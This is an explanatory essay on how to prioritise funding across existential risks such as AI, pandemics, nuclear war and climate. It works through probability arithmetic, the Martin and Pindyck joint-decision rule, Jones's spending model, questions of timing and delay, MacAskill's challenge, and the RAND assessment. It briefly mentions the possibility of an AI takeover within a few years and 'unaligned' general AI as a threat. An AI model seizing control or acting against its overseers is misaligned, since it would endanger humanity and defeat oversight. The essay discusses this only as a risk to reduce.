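If two independent risks have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91%. Removing the larger risk lowers this total by 81 percentage points, to 10%, while removing the smaller one lowers it by 1 point, to 90%. The larger risk is nine times as likely, but removing it reduces the total by 81 times as much. That factor of 81 is the ratio of the two risks' odds, which are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9.

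The gap is smaller for partial reductions. Taking one point off the larger risk lowers the total by 0.9 points, while taking one point off the smaller risk lowers it by 0.1, a ratio of nine to one.

This makes little difference at Ord's probabilities, where removing the risk from AI is worth about 3.2 times as much as removing the risk from engineered pandemics, instead of 3 times. It matters much more for someone who accepts Yampolskiy's 99.99% for AI, because removing the entire pandemic risk would then raise the chance of survival by only about 0.0003 percentage points. People this pessimistic therefore have good reason to work almost only on AI, as long as they think they can lower its risk at all.

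Reducing one risk also makes work on the others more valuable. If people cut the 90% risk to 50%, removing the 10% risk raises the chance of survival by 5 percentage points instead of 1. So although AI safety and pandemic prevention compete for money in this year's budget, spending on either makes spending on the other more useful.

### Why expensive programmes need a joint decision

Catastrophes that people survive can interact in the opposite way. In the earlier example from Martin and Pindyck, society should pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one of two coming catastrophes, but only up to 33% if the other were not coming. The other catastrophe would leave people poorer, so the losses from the first would hurt them more.

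Their general rule is that benefits add while costs multiply. For each catastrophe, let B be the benefit of preventing it and K the cost, both measured as proportional changes in well-being. The best set of programmes is the one with the highest value of:

(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / ((1 + K₁)(1 + K₂)…)

In their example with three catastrophes, the best plan leaves out the largest. Preventing that one would cost a third of consumption, and society should be willing to pay up to half. Each of the two smaller ones would cost a fifth to prevent, and society should be willing to pay up to three-eighths. These figures give B = 1 and K = 0.5 for the largest, and B = 0.6 and K = 0.25 for each of the others.

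| Catastrophes prevented | 1 + benefits | Combined cost factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest only | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| All three | 3.2 | 2.34 | 1.37 |
| Largest and one smaller | 2.6 | 1.88 | 1.39 |
| Both smaller | 2.2 | 1.56 | 1.41 |

Each programme passes a cost-benefit test by itself, but a society that pays for all three keeps only 43% of its consumption, and at that level further cuts greatly reduce welfare.

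Martin and Pindyck also apply the rule to seven real dangers, with figures they describe as speculative. With moderate risk aversion, the best plan is to prevent a major virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With high risk aversion, climate replaces bioterrorism and storms on the list. A climate catastrophe is unlikely in any given year but would do great damage, and cautious people give more weight to the worst losses. (AI is not among the seven.)

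The ordinary test works well enough for small programmes. A billion dollars is about a thousandth of 1% of the world's output, so doubling today's donations to AI safety would not make vaccine research less affordable. The rule would matter if governments spent 1% or more of national income on a single danger, which one economist thinks might be right.

### Jones on how much to spend on AI

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones begins with the value that American agencies put on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The United States also gave up about 4% of a year's output during COVID-19, when it faced a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

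In the model, people spend a share s of their income on reducing a one-time risk of extinction. They should stop when:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the worth of an average person's remaining years, about 180 times yearly consumption. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

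Jones's main case uses more optimistic assumptions about spending. The risk is 1% over ten years, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable part. If only people now alive count, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Including one future generation as large as today's population raises the best spending level to 29.5% of output.

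Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The average result was 8.1% of output, and about two-thirds of the runs gave at least 1%, but a third gave zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One per cent of American output is more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times the rough total of donations to AI safety.

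The 8.1% is an average of the spending levels that would be best if a government already knew how dangerous AI is and how well the spending works. A government has to choose before it knows either, and the best single figure could be higher or lower than that average. The model also assumes that money can buy safety at this scale. Nobody has tried to spend $310 billion a year on AI safety, and the field may not have enough good projects or trained people to use it.

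Jones's framework can also apply to other existential risks. If the risk is 0.1%, which is roughly the sceptics' figure for AI and Ord's for climate change, and the other assumptions are unchanged, the best amount to spend is zero. So for somebody who counts only people alive today, the model would justify enormous spending on AI if its risk is 1%, and none on the existential part of climate risk. The ordinary damage from warming would still be a good reason to cut emissions.

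### Side effects of speeding up or slowing down

Reducing one risk can raise others. The most important case is slowing AI down, because a safe and powerful AI might help prevent pandemics or war, and delay leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer.

Ord's estimates give a rough idea of how much risk delaying AI would add. If the total risk this century is 1 in 6 and the risk from AI is 1 in 10, the other risks together come to about 7.4%, or 0.08% a year. Even if AI would eliminate all the other risks as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would add only about 0.8 percentage points. The delay would therefore lower total risk if it cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.2%. A delay that merely let a less careful developer take the lead could fail to achieve even that small reduction.

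Delaying AI is harder to justify for someone who counts only people now alive. About 0.8% of the world's population dies each year. If AI would halve that rate, a ten-year delay would raise the average person's risk of death by about 4 percentage points. To be justified, the delay would have to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by at least that much.

In a talk, Jones (2025) considered how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year. For people with little aversion to risk, the acceptable risk was 33%. For more cautious people it fell to 2% or less, because they already live well and gain little from buying more. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept a risk of about 25%. In this calculation, dying in an AI catastrophe is no worse than dying of cancer. That may be reasonable for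 someone considering only their own prospects, but cancer leaves the next generation alive, so anyone who values future people should accept a much smaller risk.

Work on one risk can also reduce others. Rivalry between great powers is a risk factor for several catastrophes, so easing it could lower the risks from nuclear weapons and AI at once. Martin and Pindyck treat a policy that prevents both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as a single programme, with one cost and a combined benefit. A ranking that split this benefit between two entries would make the policy look less valuable than it is.

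### Which work has to start first?

There is an obvious case for working first on dangers that could arrive soon. People will have more money and knowledge for dealing with later dangers, and work on those helps only if humanity survives until then. If there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050, a programme that starts to reduce risk only after 2050 loses a tenth of its expected value, and a 50% chance would halve it.

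But the sooner danger should not always be funded first. Suppose one danger could arrive in five years and the precautions take two, while another is forty years away and its precautions take forty-five. Work on the first can wait three years, but work on the second should have started five years ago. Climate policy is partly like the second case, because power stations run for decades and the carbon dioxide they release lasts much longer. Treaties and trained experts also take years to produce, so a government that waits for an AI emergency before hiring AI experts will probably be too late.

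Short deadlines also change which projects are worth funding. If Christiano is right that a takeover could happen within three years, a ten-year research programme on AI safety would do little good unless it produced results early, while better monitoring of the systems that companies already run could help within months. The ten-year programme is still a good investment for anyone who sees a fair chance of slower progress, which may give it more time to influence events.

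In Jones's model, yearly spending to reduce the risk should be higher when the danger is closer. It should be 16.9% of output if the danger is five years away, 15.8% if it is ten years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Total spending is higher over the longer period, at about two years' output over twenty years compared with less than one year's output over five. The longer programme also leaves less risk at the end, 0.62% compared with 0.78%.

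### Splitting the money

Diminishing returns are a good reason for the world as a whole to support work on several dangers. Money does the most good when the last dollar on each danger removes the same amount of risk. If returns are logarithmic, that happens when:

spending on each danger ∝ its risk × its tractability

If all four risks were equally tractable, a world budget of $10 billion split according to Ord's figures would give about $7.4 billion to AI, $2.5 billion to engineered pandemics, and $74 million each to climate change and nuclear war. If pandemic work were twice as tractable as the rest, its share would rise from 25% to about 40%. Under the tournament superforecasters' extinction figures, 82% of the budget would go to AI, 16% to nuclear war and 2% to engineered pathogens.

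These are shares of a whole budget, so the next dollar should go to the risk where actual spending is furthest below its share, which may not be AI. When Ord's book came out, the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, according to Wiblin and colleagues. A few million dollars could have doubled its staff several times over, but the treaty has no inspections, so more staff would not necessarily have made it much more effective.

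A small donor has less reason than a government to split money between risks. A gift of ten thousand dollars hardly changes how much the next dollar will achieve, so the donor maximizes expected value by giving it all to the best option. Governments have a further reason to diversify when people disagree about the probabilities, especially if they follow robust decision rules for deep uncertainty, but they don't have to fund every risk equally.

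For people choosing a career, their own abilities may matter more than any of these ratios. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An excellent virologist would probably do more good by preventing pandemics than by becoming a mediocre AI researcher, even if AI is three times as dangerous.

### MacAskill's challenge

In 2025, MacAskill questioned whether reducing existential risk should come first. His argument relies on rough figures from the *Better Futures* essays: an 80% chance that humanity survives, and a future 10% as good as the best one if it does.

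On a scale where the best future scores 100, an 80% chance of surviving to a future that scores 10 gives an expected score of 8. Making survival certain raises the expected score to 10. If survival stays at 80%, doubling the quality of the future raises the expected score to 16, and making the future as good as possible raises it to 80. Better quality could therefore add at most 72 points, 36 times the 2 points from certain survival.

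This argument is strong on importance but much weaker on tractability, since people can describe a safer laboratory or a nuclear treaty but disagree about what would make the distant future better. Still, the shortfall in quality is so much larger than the shortfall in survival that very little progress on it would do as much good. If doubling the effort on survival removed a tenth of its 2-point shortfall, work on quality would have to remove only 1/360 of its own shortfall to match that.

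Even 1/360 may be too optimistic, because the 72 points include everything that could ever go wrong, much of it beyond anyone's influence today. The post on common mistakes gives the ideal use of resources in space as an example of a vast goal that people add to a problem without any plan for achieving it. A better constitution or moral outlook could also disappear within a few centuries, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill's argument works best for decisions that could become permanent soon, such as who controls powerful AI. Much of the work on those decisions would also help prevent a takeover or a dictatorship, so it already counts as work on existential risks.

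### How governments set priorities

Governments rarely use any of these formulas. In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. The resulting report from the research organisation RAND, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covered six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

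The assessment does not rank the six hazards in a single order. Its main chart shows how widely each hazard's consequences would spread and how good the evidence about it is. Large asteroids have global consequences and good evidence, while unaligned artificial general intelligence has global consequences and very little good evidence. For nuclear war this century, the assessment cites probabilities from negligible to more than 80%. According to the assessment, the risks from asteroids and supervolcanoes will stay level or fall over the next decade and the others will rise, but AI is too uncertain for anyone to say how much its risk will increase.

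The kind of work then depends on how good the evidence is. Willis and colleagues recommend detailed plans where the evidence is good enough and more research where it is poor. They also recommend that governments adapt their planning to uncertainties that research cannot resolve. This matters most for AI, because good evidence may come too late.

The assessment also covers tractability. A supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years, and an asteroid impact with global effects about once in 10 million, so the eruption is more than 600 times as likely in any year. But astronomers can find large asteroids early and engineers have experimental ways to deflect them, whereas there is no credible way to prevent an eruption. Money for supervolcanoes should therefore go to warnings, evacuation and food supplies. The table of responses lists no recovery measures for AI because the possible outcomes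 are too uncertain to plan for. That makes prevention more urgent, though it may also mean that nobody has looked hard enough at how people could regain control after a partial failure.

Many governments also keep a national risk register, which plots dangers on a grid of likelihood against impact. Britain's grid has five bands for each. Such grids are easy to read and let officials compare floods with cyberattacks, but the risk analyst Tony Cox argued in 2008 that they can give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

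A grid that sorts risks into bands by likelihood and impact can rank a risk with a far lower expected death toll above one with a higher toll. In a made-up grid, the upper band starts at 5% for likelihood and 1,000 deaths for impact. A 6% chance of a disaster that kills 2,000 people falls in the upper band for both. A 4% chance of one that kills a billion falls in the upper band for impact only, so it gets a lower rating. Yet the expected toll is 120 deaths for the first disaster and 40 million for the second.

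More bands would help, but the top one would still have no upper limit, so it could hold both a severe flood and human extinction. Cox also found that when rarer dangers are more severe, as is often the case with catastrophes, a grid can do worse than choosing at random. A grid also leaves out cost. Two dangers in the same square may cost very different amounts to reduce, so an official deciding where to send the next billion would still have to estimate how much it would reduce each danger.
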